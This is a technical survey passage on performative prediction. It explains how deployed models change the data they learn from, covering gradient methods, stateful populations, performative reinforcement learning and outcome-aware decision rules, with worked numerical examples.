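A pricing example shows what the correction does. Suppose demand for a product is 10 − 2p at price p (the numbers are invented). A seller who takes current demand as fixed expects a higher price to bring in more money, and keeps raising it until nobody buys, at p = 5. The slope of revenue is the sum of a learning term, 10 − 2p, and a steering term, −2p. It is zero at p = 2.50, where revenue is highest. In a simulation by Izzo and colleagues with five products, complete retraining kept every price at the maximum allowed. Performative gradient descent first moved prices in the same wrong direction as ordinary gradient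 descent, then reversed and reached the best prices. Compared with ordinary gradient descent, it lowered the loss by about 9% in their simulated spam filter and by more than a factor of ten in a regression problem.

Step size matters because noise hides the difference in data between successive models that are nearly identical, while the curve between models that are far apart may bend too much for a straight-line estimate. The main convergence theorem covers a model with one parameter, normally distributed data and a performative risk that is already convex. It guarantees reaching a point where the gradient is small, and suggests that progress stops after about δ^(−4/5) deployments if each estimate of f is off by up to δ. For δ = 0.01, that is around 40 deployments, again ignoring constants.

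A larger obstacle is that the method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. Izzo and colleagues consider this feasible because many systems are updated every few days. At that rate, a scorecard with ten parameters needs about a month of history. A neural network has far too many parameters for this to work, unless people react to only a few summary features of the model. They may well do so, since few borrowers know a bank's coefficients but all of them know the interest rate they were offered.

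### Ruling out models without deploying them

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) assumes no formula for the reaction to a deployed model. It treats the choice of model as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and learns a machine's payout only by playing it. But deploying a model gives the learner a whole dataset rather than a single payout, and the learner can compute every other model's loss on that dataset.

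That loss differs from the other model's performative risk because the other model would have produced different data. But if the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, the two differ by at most Lε times the distance between the models. Each deployment therefore gives a lower and an upper bound on the risk of every candidate, and the learner can discard any candidate whose lower bound is above the smallest upper bound.

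In the coin example, suppose θ lies between 0 and 0.5, L = 1 and there is enough data to ignore sampling error. The learner deploys θ = 0.3 and observes a rate of 83%. On these data, a candidate θ′ has a loss of 0.1411 + (θ′ − 0.33)², and its performative risk is within 0.1 × |θ′ − 0.3| of this loss. The smallest upper bound on performative risk for any candidate is 0.142. Every candidate below 0.26 or above 0.46 has a lower bound above 0.142, so one deployment eliminates 60% of the range.

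The full algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it covers the remaining region of models with a grid, deploys models from the grid, each for long enough to reach a set precision, and discards the models it can rule out after each deployment. It then halves the permitted error and lays a finer grid over the models that are left. If deployment doesn't change the data at all, the first dataset is enough to evaluate every model, up to sampling error.

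Performance is measured by regret, here the total performative risk of all deployed models minus what the optimum would have incurred over the same period. After T deployments it grows no faster than about

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (Lε)^(d/(d+2)).

The number d, called the zooming dimension, reflects how many nearly optimal models the learner must tell apart, and is at most the number of parameters. The algorithm does not require the performative risk to be convex, but it can be slow. If d = 10, the part of the average regret from reactions shrinks like T^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as many deployments. When the learner can assume a location family, a variant of the algorithm removes this term and leaves total regret of order √T.

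The learner also has to supply a value for ε. If the learner in the coin example used 0.01 instead of 0.1, its bounds would be too narrow. After the first deployment, it would keep only candidates between about 0.31 and 0.36 and permanently discard the optimum at 0.375.

### What a wrong model of the reaction costs

The two-stage learner can be misled even more easily. Suppose chance raises the observed rate at θ = 0.4 from 84% to 86%, which is quite possible with 1,000 people. The learner then infers ε = 0.2 and μ = 0.28, and deploys θ = 0.467. Its performative risk is 0.1442, which is worse than the 0.1420 from ordinary training, even though ordinary training ignores the reaction.

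More data would correct that mistake, but not a wrong assumption about how the outcome responds to the forecast. Suppose that the outcome rate rises with θ only up to θ = 0.2 and then stays at 82%. A learner who tries θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2 sees rates of 81% and 82%, fits a straight line and again chooses 0.375, although the true optimum is 0.32. More observations at the same two settings would not reveal the error, because the line fits both. The chosen model's risk is 0.1506, which is higher than the 0.1480 that ordinary training would have given at θ = 0.3.

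Lin and Zrnic (2023) analyse both kinds of mistake in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*. Statistical error is the largest gap between the risk under the fitted map and the risk under the best map in the assumed family. Misspecification error is the largest gap between the risk under that best map and the true risk. The chosen model's risk exceeds the optimum's by at most twice the sum of these two errors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a simple wrong formula can still beat a search without one when data are scarce and the formula isn't too wrong. The straight line above would have been a good choice if the response had levelled off at θ = 0.4. A learner who distrusts the fitted formula can also choose the model that does best under the worst map within some distance of it. Kehrenberg and colleagues include this approach in their survey. It is safer but more cautious, and someone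 has to choose the distance.

### What logs can and cannot reveal

Since experiments on people are costly, an institution might hope to use its existing records to learn how people react to its predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when this works. They assume that predictions affect people's outcomes but not their features, and that each person responds only to their own prediction. They want to learn the expected outcome for someone with features x if the institution were to predict ŷ.

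A learner cannot identify the best model from the logs of a single deterministic model, however many there are, because everyone with the same features received the same prediction. If the coin's learner has only deployed θ = 0.3, the log shows a rate of 83% for X = 1. That rate fits three cases equally well: μ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, μ = 0.33 and ε = 0, or μ = 0.18 and ε = 0.5. The best θ would be 0.375 in the first case, 0.33 in the second and the largest value allowed in the third.

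Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the log is enough:

- The predictions contain some randomness, for instance noise that the institution added to protect privacy, so similar people received different predictions.
- The deployed model is much more intricate than the direct link between features and outcomes. Its wiggles then show up in the outcomes only if the predictions had an effect.
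- The predictions come in steps, such as risk grades. Two applicants on either side of a boundary are almost identical but get different grades, so a jump in outcomes there is due to the grade.

In these cases the institution can train an ordinary model on both the features and the old prediction, and use it to estimate what would happen under a new rule. This requires a log of past predictions, which many institutions don't keep. When outcomes are yes or no, the remaining optimisation is trivial. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method that computes the expected loss of predicting yes and of predicting no for each person, then chooses the prediction with the lower loss. The institution can later change the loss function without collecting new data, as long as the estimates are good wherever the new loss depends on them.

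These results are hard to apply to large neural networks, because their losses aren't convex in their parameters. One line of work in the survey measures the distance between two models by how much their predictions differ. With that measure, retraining can provably converge if the loss is convex in the predictions, as squared error is for any network, but it converges to a stable model rather than the optimum.

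A learner can also keep a pretrained network unchanged and correct its predictions if the reaction changes only how common each outcome is. Suppose a network trained on mail that was half spam gives a message a 30% chance of being spam, or odds of 3 to 7. If the operator expects a new filter to cut spam to a fifth of all mail, the odds fall by a factor of four, to 3 to 28, and the corrected probability is just under 10%. The operator has to learn only how the filter changes the share of spam, but the correction fails if spammers also rewrite their messages.

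### Measuring the reaction from outside

Outsiders can sometimes supply the randomness that a company's logs lack. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an online search experiment that measured performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the page appeared, imitating an update to the ranking. Comparing clicks across arrangements gave the causal effect of a result's position, without any help from the search company. The effect of any one rearrangement is only a lower limit on performative power, because the firm could make a more influential change.

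A learner can use such a measurement to decide whether the methods in this section are worth the trouble. Suppose no model can move people's data by more than P on average from where it would be without a model, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement. Then every model's performative risk is within LP of its ordinary risk on the unmoved data. Ordinary training therefore comes within 2LP of the optimum, so a firm loses little by ignoring its influence on the data when P is small.

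Clicks respond immediately and are a poor guide to how borrowers behave. The Mexican credit-card trial is a better one. It varied interest rates at random, which was in effect the first stage of the two-stage method.

### Changing people and learning from them

All these methods learn from people a model has already affected, but the model may later be used on many others. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how far the error on the first group can understate the error on everyone. Suppose a job centre in Bavaria predicts who will stay unemployed and sends those at high risk to training courses, which help some of them find work. The centre retrains the model on the resulting records, and the German employment agency then wants to use it nationwide.

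The answer is a set of upper bounds that assume little about the reaction except that its sensitivity is limited. One part of each bound shrinks as the number of people in the sample, n, grows. A second part grows with m/n, the share of them whose data changed after the predictions, and a larger sample doesn't remove it unless that share tends to zero. This second part also grows with each round of retraining, exponentially if reactions are strong. So the more people the centre helps, the weaker its guarantee for people it has not yet seen. In the worst case, people in the sample react in ways that make the predictions come true, while people in the wider population react in ways that make them false, as if drivers in San Francisco trusted a routing app and drivers in the rest of the Bay Area did the opposite.

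Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one changed feature two weeks later. With 95% confidence, the model's error on the population exceeds its error on the retraining data by at most 0.30, of which 0.29 comes from the changed records and 0.01 from sampling. Error is measured as logistic loss, and always predicting a 50% chance would score 0.69, so the guarantee is weak even though only 3% of the sample had changed. The records contain no predictions, so the example shows how the bound behaves but not how job seekers react to being scored.

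Whether changing people's data helps a learner depends on what the learner assumes about their reaction. In the two-stage method, the learner assumes a formula for the reaction and changes data on purpose, because bigger changes help it estimate the formula. The trade-off arises without such a formula, when altered records are a less reliable guide to people who have not yet encountered the model. Rodemann and colleagues advise the agency to roll out the initial model, fitted before anyone had reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee, and to use the altered records from Bavaria to estimate what share of the country will respond.

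## What if people react slowly, or remember earlier models?

Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the distribution map D(θ) depends only on the current model, not on earlier ones. It also assumes that people have finished reacting by the time the next batch of data arrives. Borrowers may need months to pay down a credit card, and some hear of a new scoring rule later than others. A lender that retrains every month therefore collects data from people who are still responding to several earlier models.

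### A population with memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, Tr, which depends on the current data as well as the model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

The distribution dₜ is the state of the population in period t. If the institution keeps deploying the same θ and the population settles, it settles at a distribution d_θ with Tr(d_θ; θ) = d_θ. Brown and colleagues define equilibrium as a stable pair of a model and a distribution, where the distribution has settled under the model and no other model fits that distribution better. Once an institution reaches such a pair, the distribution stays the same under further deployment, and retraining doesn't change the model.

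Their convergence theorem limits the effect of the past and the effect of the model with a single number:

W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below 1, any two populations under the same model become more alike each period, so every model has exactly one settled distribution. Retraining converges to a stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where β and γ are the smoothness and convexity of the loss. When β and γ are equal, this requires ε to be below ½, whereas without memory the limit would be 1.

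The limit is lower because reactions accumulate. In a counterexample from the paper, everyone's outcome in the next period is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the present outcome and θ is the model's prediction. With squared error, retraining sets θ equal to d, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εd. Outcomes approach 5 if ε = 0.4 but grow without bound if ε = 0.6. A memoryless population with outcomes of 1 + 0.6θ would settle at 2.5.

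Waiting for people to settle before each retraining wouldn't help. Under a fixed θ, outcomes settle at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so changing θ by one unit eventually moves them by ε/(1 − ε), or 1.5 units when ε = 0.6. Substituting this long-run sensitivity into Perdomo and colleagues' original condition gives ε/(1 − ε) < γ/β, which is the new condition rearranged.

### Groups that learn at different speeds

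Memory doesn't always make convergence harder. Brown and colleagues also consider k equally large groups, where the first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Because each group responds to only one model, reactions don't accumulate, and retraining converges under the original condition, ε < γ/β, only more slowly.

The institution can retrain every period, or wait k periods until all the groups have reacted to the current model. Brown and colleagues compared the two schedules in the loan simulation from Perdomo and colleagues, with three groups that each started as a copy of the original applicants. Retraining every period reached equilibrium sooner at every strength of reaction they tried. Waiting needed fewer retrainings when reactions were weak or moderate, which matters if each retraining is expensive.

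Late information put the slower groups at a disadvantage. At the middle strength, the first group received 2.37% more predictions of "unlikely to default" than the last group over the first ten periods, even though the groups began identical. Waiting reduced this gap only to 2.09%, although Brown and colleagues had conjectured that it would be fairer. The gap closed once the model stopped changing, so it might never close if a lender keeps changing its model.

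### Judging a model after one period

A third kind of population moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards its final reaction each period. If the fraction is a fifth, then

Tr(d; θ) = 0.8d + 0.2D(θ),

and after k periods the share of the effect that has appeared is 1 − 0.8ᵏ. That is 20% after one period, 49% after three and 89% after ten. Reaching 99% takes 21 periods.

The biased coin example shows how this affects an evaluation. Suppose nobody has used a forecast before, so when X = +1 the coin comes up 1 on 80% of tosses. A team compares the model from ordinary training (θ = 0.3) with the performative optimum (θ = 0.375) on two separate populations.

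| Periods in use | Share of effect visible | Loss at θ = 0.3 | Loss at θ = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1564 | 0.1600 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.1512 | 0.1519 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.1439 | 0.1405 |
| Settled | 100% | 0.1420 | 0.1375 |

After one period the team would reject the better model, because its forecast of 87.5% is far from the observed rate of 80.75% and the steering that would make up for the error has barely begun. The ranking reverses in the fourth period. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the first-period losses are correct for that period.

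The team would also underestimate the reaction. The rate has risen by 0.0075 for a change of 0.375 in θ, so the team would estimate a sensitivity of 0.02, while the long-run value is 0.1. Using the two-stage method from the previous section, it would then choose θ = 0.3125, not much above the value from ordinary training.

People's memory of earlier models also distorts later tests. If the team lets people settle under θ = 0.375 and then switches them to θ = 0.3, the loss in the first period is 0.1384. This is lower than the long-run loss of 0.1420 under θ = 0.3, because people have not yet fully adjusted to the switch and the previous model had made them more predictable.

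Repeated retraining converges here, but each round removes only 18% of the distance to the stable model, compared with 90% for the memoryless coin. Brown and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because memory alone makes ε at least 0.8, well over the theorem's limit of ½, even though the coin responds only weakly to the model. Failing the theorem's condition is therefore poor evidence that retraining won't converge.

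### Estimating the settled loss before people settle

The long-term performative risk of a model is its average loss after the population has settled:

PR*(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from d_θ.

A developer could measure the long-term loss by deploying each candidate model and waiting, but at 21 periods per candidate this soon becomes impractical. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) estimates the gradient of this loss while people are still adapting. The method assumes that a few numbers u, such as averages, describe the population's data and change according to an unknown rule uₜ = m(θₜ, uₜ₋₁).

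Two slopes of this rule matter. Let a be the change in u within one period when θ changes by one unit, and let b be the share of last period's change in u that carries over to this one. If the developer changes θ and leaves it there, the effects add up to

a + ab + ab² + … = a/(1 − b).

This sum is the model's long-run effect on the data. With several parameters, a and b are matrices, and the formula becomes (I − b)⁻¹a.

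For the coin, two periods are enough to find the long-run effect if the developer knows the rates exactly. Starting from a steady 80%, the developer deploys θ = 0.3 and sees 80.6%. The previous period's rate was unchanged, so the rise came from θ alone and a = 0.006/0.3 = 0.02. The developer keeps θ = 0.3 for another period and sees 81.08%. This time only the previous period's rate has changed, by 0.6 points, and the new rate rose by 0.48 points, so b = 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. The long-run effect is a/(1 − b) = 0.02/0.2 = 0.1, which is the correct sensitivity, even though only 36% of the reaction has appeared.

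The full algorithm, Stateful PerfGD, does this continuously:

1. Deploy the current model and estimate u from the new data.
2. Compare recent changes in u with recent changes in θ and in the previous u, to estimate a and b.
3. Compute the long-run effect and use it in the steering term of the gradient.
4. Take a small step downhill, add a little random noise to θ so that future data remain informative, and repeat.

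In one simulation, the population needed 64 periods to get within 1% of its final state, but each method had only 50 deployments. Stateful PerfGD still came close to the optimum, while methods that had to wait for the population to respond to each model fell well short. In a simulated spam filter, Stateful PerfGD reached the optimum in six deployments, while ordinary gradient steps ended at a stable model with about 10% higher loss.

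Because the method divides by 1 − b, a small error in b can greatly change the estimated long-run effect when people adapt slowly. If the coin's developer saw a second rise of 0.54 points instead of 0.48, the estimate of b would be 0.9 and the long-run effect would double to 0.2. With a fresh sample of people each period, telling these two rises apart would require samples of millions of people. The method also needs at least twice as many past deployments as the model has parameters. For large models, Izzo and colleagues suggest estimating only the reaction to a score that people see, if the developer knows which score matters.

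### Settled loss against total loss

A model with the lowest settled loss may be a bad choice while people are adapting. In the coin example, θ = 0.375 has a higher loss than θ = 0.3 for three periods, and its total loss doesn't fall below that of θ = 0.3 until the eighth. A lender that expects to replace its model within seven periods should choose θ = 0.3.

Discounting has a similar effect. If each period's loss counts 0.8 times as much as the previous period's, the two models have the same total loss over an unlimited future. A higher discount factor favors the long-run optimum, and a lower one favors the model from ordinary training.

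A planner who can change the model every period does better than either. It would start with a lower θ and raise it as people adapt, which keeps the forecasts closer to the current rate. With a discount factor of 0.9, this planner would raise θ only to 0.362 and keep it there, even after everybody had settled. Moving up to 0.375 would lower the settled loss, but it would increase forecast error immediately and make the tosses more predictable only later. So the planner's final θ can differ from the one that minimises the settled loss, unless later periods count as much as early ones. Izzo and colleagues minimise the settled loss and leave the total loss over time for future work.

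In practice the population may never settle, because the world also changes for other reasons. Lee and Zrnic study repeated retraining when outside drift moves the stable model itself. They show that retraining's total excess loss, compared with deploying the current stable model in every period, is at most a constant multiple of the sum of two distances: how far retraining started from the first stable model, and how far the stable model has travelled since. Outside drift also weakens the feedback. If the model never influences more than half of the data, retraining can handle reactions twice as strong as it otherwise could. But their population has no memory, so their results don't cover slow reactions combined with drift.

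Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee for no-regret algorithms to any kind of memory, but it still compares alternatives only on data that the deployed models produced. A news app that has already driven some readers away could meet this standard by predicting the behaviour of those who remain. To account for the readers it lost, the app has to compare what would happen under different choices, as reinforcement learning does.

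### When the policy changes the rules

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes fixed rules for how a person's state changes after each action and what rewards follow. People may also react to the policy as a whole. Suppose a tutoring app gives easier exercises after a wrong answer. The theory covers how an exercise changes what a pupil knows. But once pupils notice the policy, some start making mistakes on purpose, and the same exercise no longer has the same effect.

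In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) let the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. The definitions of stability and optimality for models extend to policies. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it produces, and an optimal policy yields the most reward when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces.

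Even with one state and two actions, these can differ. Their example can be recast as a music app, with invented numbers. The app plays an unfamiliar song with probability θ. A familiar song earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, because some variety makes the favourites more enjoyable, and an unfamiliar one earns 0.5 − 0.2θ. An app that plays only favourites earns 0.5 per song and is stable, since unfamiliar songs would earn 0.5 too. An app that plays an unfamiliar song a quarter of the time earns 0.45 on those and 0.55 on the rest, an average of 0.525. But if its developer retrains it on the resulting data, it drops the unfamiliar songs because favourites earned more, and the average falls to 0.5.

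Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment changes smoothly and the objective includes a large enough penalty. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. This makes total reward a simple sum, Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), from which they subtract the penalty (λ/2)‖d‖². Because the transitions shift with the policy, the set of possible occupancy measures does too. They handle this new complication by working with the dual of the optimisation problem, in which the constraints that define this set become part of the objective.

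The required penalty can be enormous. With S states, discount factor γ, and sensitivities ε_r for rewards and ε_p for transitions, the theorem needs

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to be about two million for the theorem to apply. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their discounted total is at most 10, so the penalty would far outweigh them and the policy would hardly respond to rewards. Retraining may well converge with a smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

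*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the result to a standard model of problems with very many states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) adds memory, so that the rules in one period depend on the previous rules as well as on the policy. Its new algorithm keeps a policy in place for several periods and trains on the data from all of them, which reduces the data it needs from each. In simulations, the algorithm converged faster than retraining every period or waiting several periods and training on only the latest data.

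### Reaching the optimal policy

Retraining would never find the music app's best policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy with a number of trials that grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks. The method's central idea is to measure each policy in the environment that policy produces.

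Suppose the app currently plays unfamiliar songs 10% of the time. The developer deploys two policies, at 5% and 15%, and lets listeners react to each. The averages are 0.509 and 0.521, so the slope is 0.012/0.1 = 0.12. This is positive, so the app should play more unfamiliar songs. Retraining on the 10% data would have led to the opposite conclusion, because favourites score higher in that data.

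With many states and actions, the algorithm repeats this comparison in random directions and averages the results into a gradient. For each state, it then finds the action with the highest gradient and moves the policy partway towards almost always choosing that action. This partial move is a Frank-Wolfe step. The objective includes a bonus for randomness, and the algorithm keeps every action's probability above a small minimum, because the gradient would otherwise grow without limit.

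A gradient method could get stuck at a local peak. Chen and Huang rule this out when the environment reacts smoothly, every policy visits every state often enough, and the randomness bonus is strong compared with the reaction. Any policy with zero gradient is then optimal for the objective that includes the bonus, though not necessarily for the original objective.

To get within Δ of the optimum, the method needs on the order of 1/Δ⁴ policy evaluations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 evaluations, and halving the error takes sixteen times as many. At one deployment a day, 10,000 evaluations would take about 27 years. A company could test many policies at once on separate groups of users if the groups don't influence each other. The theory also assumes that the environment responds in full to each trial policy. If people need 21 periods to adapt, each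 evaluation takes 21 periods.

### Local and global stability

In supervised learning, an institution that can't find a stable model can randomise over several. Mandal shows why this works less well in reinforcement learning by separating two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no single policy would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produced. It is locally stable if no small change of policy would have helped, when a change of action in each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies visit that state. This weighting ignores the fact that a different policy would visit different states.

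The two differ in Mandal's survival chain. A process must pass through a series of stages, with two possible actions at each. In environment A, action 1 is safe and action 2 risks failure, and in environment B the reverse is true. Failure ends the process with no reward, and survival to the end brings a reward of 1 in every later period. A deployed policy always faces the environment in which it is less likely to survive.

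Suppose there are ten stages, and the wrong action at any stage carries a 20% risk of failure. The operator mixes two policies, each of which chooses the two actions almost equally often, so that A and B each occur half the time. The process then survives each stage with probability 0.9 and all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Switching to action 1 at a single stage gains nothing, because the process then survives that stage with probability 1 in A and 0.8 in B, which still averages 0.9. The mixture is therefore locally stable. But a policy that chose action 1 at all ten stages would survive with certainty in A and with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, in B, an average of 55%.

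No other mixture solves the problem. Mandal proves that for every mixture in this chain, some fixed policy would have raised the chance of survival by at least 6.25 percentage points. With a single stage, local and global stability are the same, because there is no later stage for a change to affect.

Local stability is always achievable. In each state, Mandal's algorithm shifts probability towards high-value actions, and does so faster in states the policy visits often. The remaining gap to local stability shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T deployments, however abruptly the environment reacts.

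For global stability, Mandal assumes that no policy can move the transition probabilities far from some reference. If ε_P bounds that distance, a similar algorithm gets within

γε_P/(1 − γ)³

of global stability as T grows. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01 this is 9, when the highest possible total reward is 10, so the guarantee says very little. Mandal also proves that no algorithm can always get below γε_P/(8(1 − γ)), about 0.011 in this case, but the proof covers only learners with limited data, here about 8,300 recorded runs if there are twenty actions. A survival chain with two stages gives a much smaller limit, proportional to ε_P², and no amount of data can remove that one. The true floor for this case could lie almost anywhere between a negligible error and a useless guarantee.

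### When reinforcement learning is worth its data

Izzo and colleagues say that going from immediate to slow reactions is like going from bandit problems to reinforcement learning. Longer horizons require more data, and the theory gives a rough idea of how much. Mandal's algorithm for local stability needs a number of recorded runs proportional to SA/((1 − γ)⁴Δ²), for S states, A actions and an error of Δ. With 100 states, 10 actions and an error of a tenth of the highest possible total reward, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a myopic objective (γ = 0) needs 100,000 runs, γ = 0.9 needs ten million and γ = 0.99 needs a billion. These figures come from guarantees for one algorithm, and practical systems often need fewer runs.

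Brown and colleagues see their work as a way to find out when an institution can avoid estimating a value for every state and action. If it only issues predictions, and people react mildly and settle, retraining ends near the model with the lowest loss once reactions have settled. If reactions are stronger but still settle, the institution can estimate the long-run effect and correct for it.

Reinforcement learning is worth using when an action changes what the system can usefully do next for the same person, and when the best action depends on that person's state. For example, when a ride-hailing company sends a driver across town, that determines which passengers the driver can reach next. The company also sees the result within minutes and makes hundreds of millions of matches a year. A lender with a few thousand customers and three-year loans has the same kind of problem but far too little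 data.

### Agents that never stop learning

Developers usually train a reinforcement learning agent, freeze it and retrain it when its performance drops. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that most deployed agents should keep learning instead. Their claim covers agents that still receive a reward signal after deployment and operate in a world too complex to master. They reason that no policy such an agent can reach will always remain the best, because the agent's own actions, outside events, new goals and unfamiliar situations keep changing the problem. An agent that stops learning therefore gets less reward than it could have. They exempt cases like checkers, which a program has solved completely.

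In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a matching system that updates itself from live results. It brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year and shortened pickup times. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, collects new data and updates its model every one and a half to two hours. It now makes 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. However, Cursor's reward covers only the immediate response to each suggestion. Although the system learns continually, its objective is myopic and does not account for whether its suggestions make a programmer's code harder to maintain next month.

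Behdin and colleagues answer several objections. They accept that scheduled retraining is also a form of adaptation, but people decide when it happens, and an agent might choose better moments. They argue that a fixed policy can become unsafe as the world changes, even if developers have tested it thoroughly. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the agent misbehaves. They concede that their argument applies only where the reward signal is available and trustworthy.

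Slow reactions make that condition hard to meet. If people move a fifth of the way toward their new behavior each day, an agent that updates every two hours sees rewards that mostly reflect its earlier policies. It may credit the latest policy with goodwill that an older one built up, or abandon a good change before the benefit appears. Lyft handled part of this problem with switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies over time and compare the results. These experiments work well when the effects of one policy fade before the next measurement. Effects on drivers' positions may fade that quickly, but customers' loyalty could take much longer to change.

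## Is accuracy the right goal when a prediction triggers action?

The methods described so far aim for a low loss on the data a model produces, and that loss usually measures forecast error. But a school that helps every pupil its model flags as likely to drop out hopes those forecasts will be wrong. The school has to decide whether it wants to predict the outcome or improve it, because the two goals can lead to opposite decisions.

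### Forecasting and steering

Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study a special case of performative prediction that makes this choice explicit. Each person has features x, drawn from a fixed distribution. The institution makes a prediction or decision ŷ, and the outcome y is then 1 with probability p*(x, ŷ) and 0 otherwise. In this setting, which they call outcome performativity, the prediction can change the outcome but not the features. A dropout warning fits, because it may affect whether a pupil graduates but can't alter last year's test scores. Loan applicants who adjust their features to a model do not fit, and Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that drivers who follow route advice don't either, since drivers affect one another's travel times.

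The institution sets its goal by choosing a loss. Squared error, (ŷ − y)², is low when the forecast is right, while the loss 1 − y is low when the pupil graduates, whatever the forecast. Suppose a school helps the pupils it flags as at risk (ŷ = 0) and does not help the others (ŷ = 1), and consider two hypothetical pupils with invented chances of graduating.

| Pupil | Graduates without help | Graduates with help | Squared error if not flagged | Squared error if flagged |
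|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Ben | 30% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A school that minimises squared error flags Ben but not Ana, so the help goes to the pupil who benefits less. If the school flagged Ana, its prediction would be wrong nine times out of ten, because the help works for her. A school that minimises 1 − y flags both. If it has only one place, it chooses Ana, because help raises her chances by 60 points and Ben's by only 10.

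### One predictor for many losses

The two graduation columns are enough to find the best decision under either loss, or under a third that also counts the cost of help. Kim and Perdomo call a predictor that serves many losses in this way a performative omnipredictor. It estimates a probability p̃(x, ŷ) for every possible decision, and for a given loss ℓ the institution chooses

f(x) = the ŷ that minimises E[ℓ(x, ŷ, y)], with y drawn from p̃(x, ŷ).

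An omnipredictor f is defined relative to a collection of losses and a class of decision rules. For every loss in the collection, f must do at most ε worse in reality than the best rule in the class. The true p* meets this standard but may be far too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo prove that a simpler omnipredictor always exists. Its size depends on the losses, the rules, the number of possible decisions and ε, but not on the complexity of p*.

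An ordinary regression may fail to find the best action for each person. Suppose that shy pupils graduate 80% of the time with a tutor and 20% with a study group, and that the figures are reversed for outgoing pupils. If a school has equal numbers of shy and outgoing pupils and assigns the two kinds of help at random, half the pupils graduate in each personality group and with each kind of help. A logistic regression that adds up separate effects of personality and help therefore predicts 50% for everyone and can't recommend one kind of help over the other. An interaction term would fix this case, but in general nobody knows which terms are missing.

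Kim and Perdomo's algorithm starts with a rough predictor and audits it. It searches for a loss and a decision rule whose average loss under p̃ differs from the real average by more than ε, corrects p̃ accordingly and searches again. The number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/ε². The audit covers every rule in the class and also the rules that p̃ itself recommends. Once it finds no more discrepancies, the guarantee takes three steps:

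1. The real loss of the recommended rule is within ε of its predicted loss.
2. Its predicted loss is no higher than any other rule's, because the institution chose it to be the best according to p̃.
3. The predicted loss of every rule in the class is within ε of its real loss.

The recommended rule is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best rule in the class.

The audit requires data from decisions the institution made at random. A school would have to assign help by lottery for a while, but it wouldn't have to deploy every candidate rule. An institution that doubts whether its predictions affect outcomes could first test this by intervention, as *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes. The theory assumes nothing about how strongly or smoothly people react, but it assumes yes-or-no outcomes and a limited set of possible decisions.

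A separate forecast for each action also avoids self-defeating loops. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid-19 example with the same loop as the school district's forecasts. An authority acts, and prevents an outbreak, only if the forecast probability of an outbreak exceeds one half. No single forecast can be right, but the forecast "an outbreak without action, none with it" is correct whatever the authority does. This requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the action, which would not hold if a pupil became discouraged on learning about the flag.

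### An early warning system in Wisconsin

Wisconsin ran a system of this kind, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), from 2012 to 2023. It estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating on time from more than 40 features, such as test scores, family income and school size, and labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) evaluated DEWS on about 215,000 pupils by comparing their eighth-grade DEWS scores with whether they later graduated.

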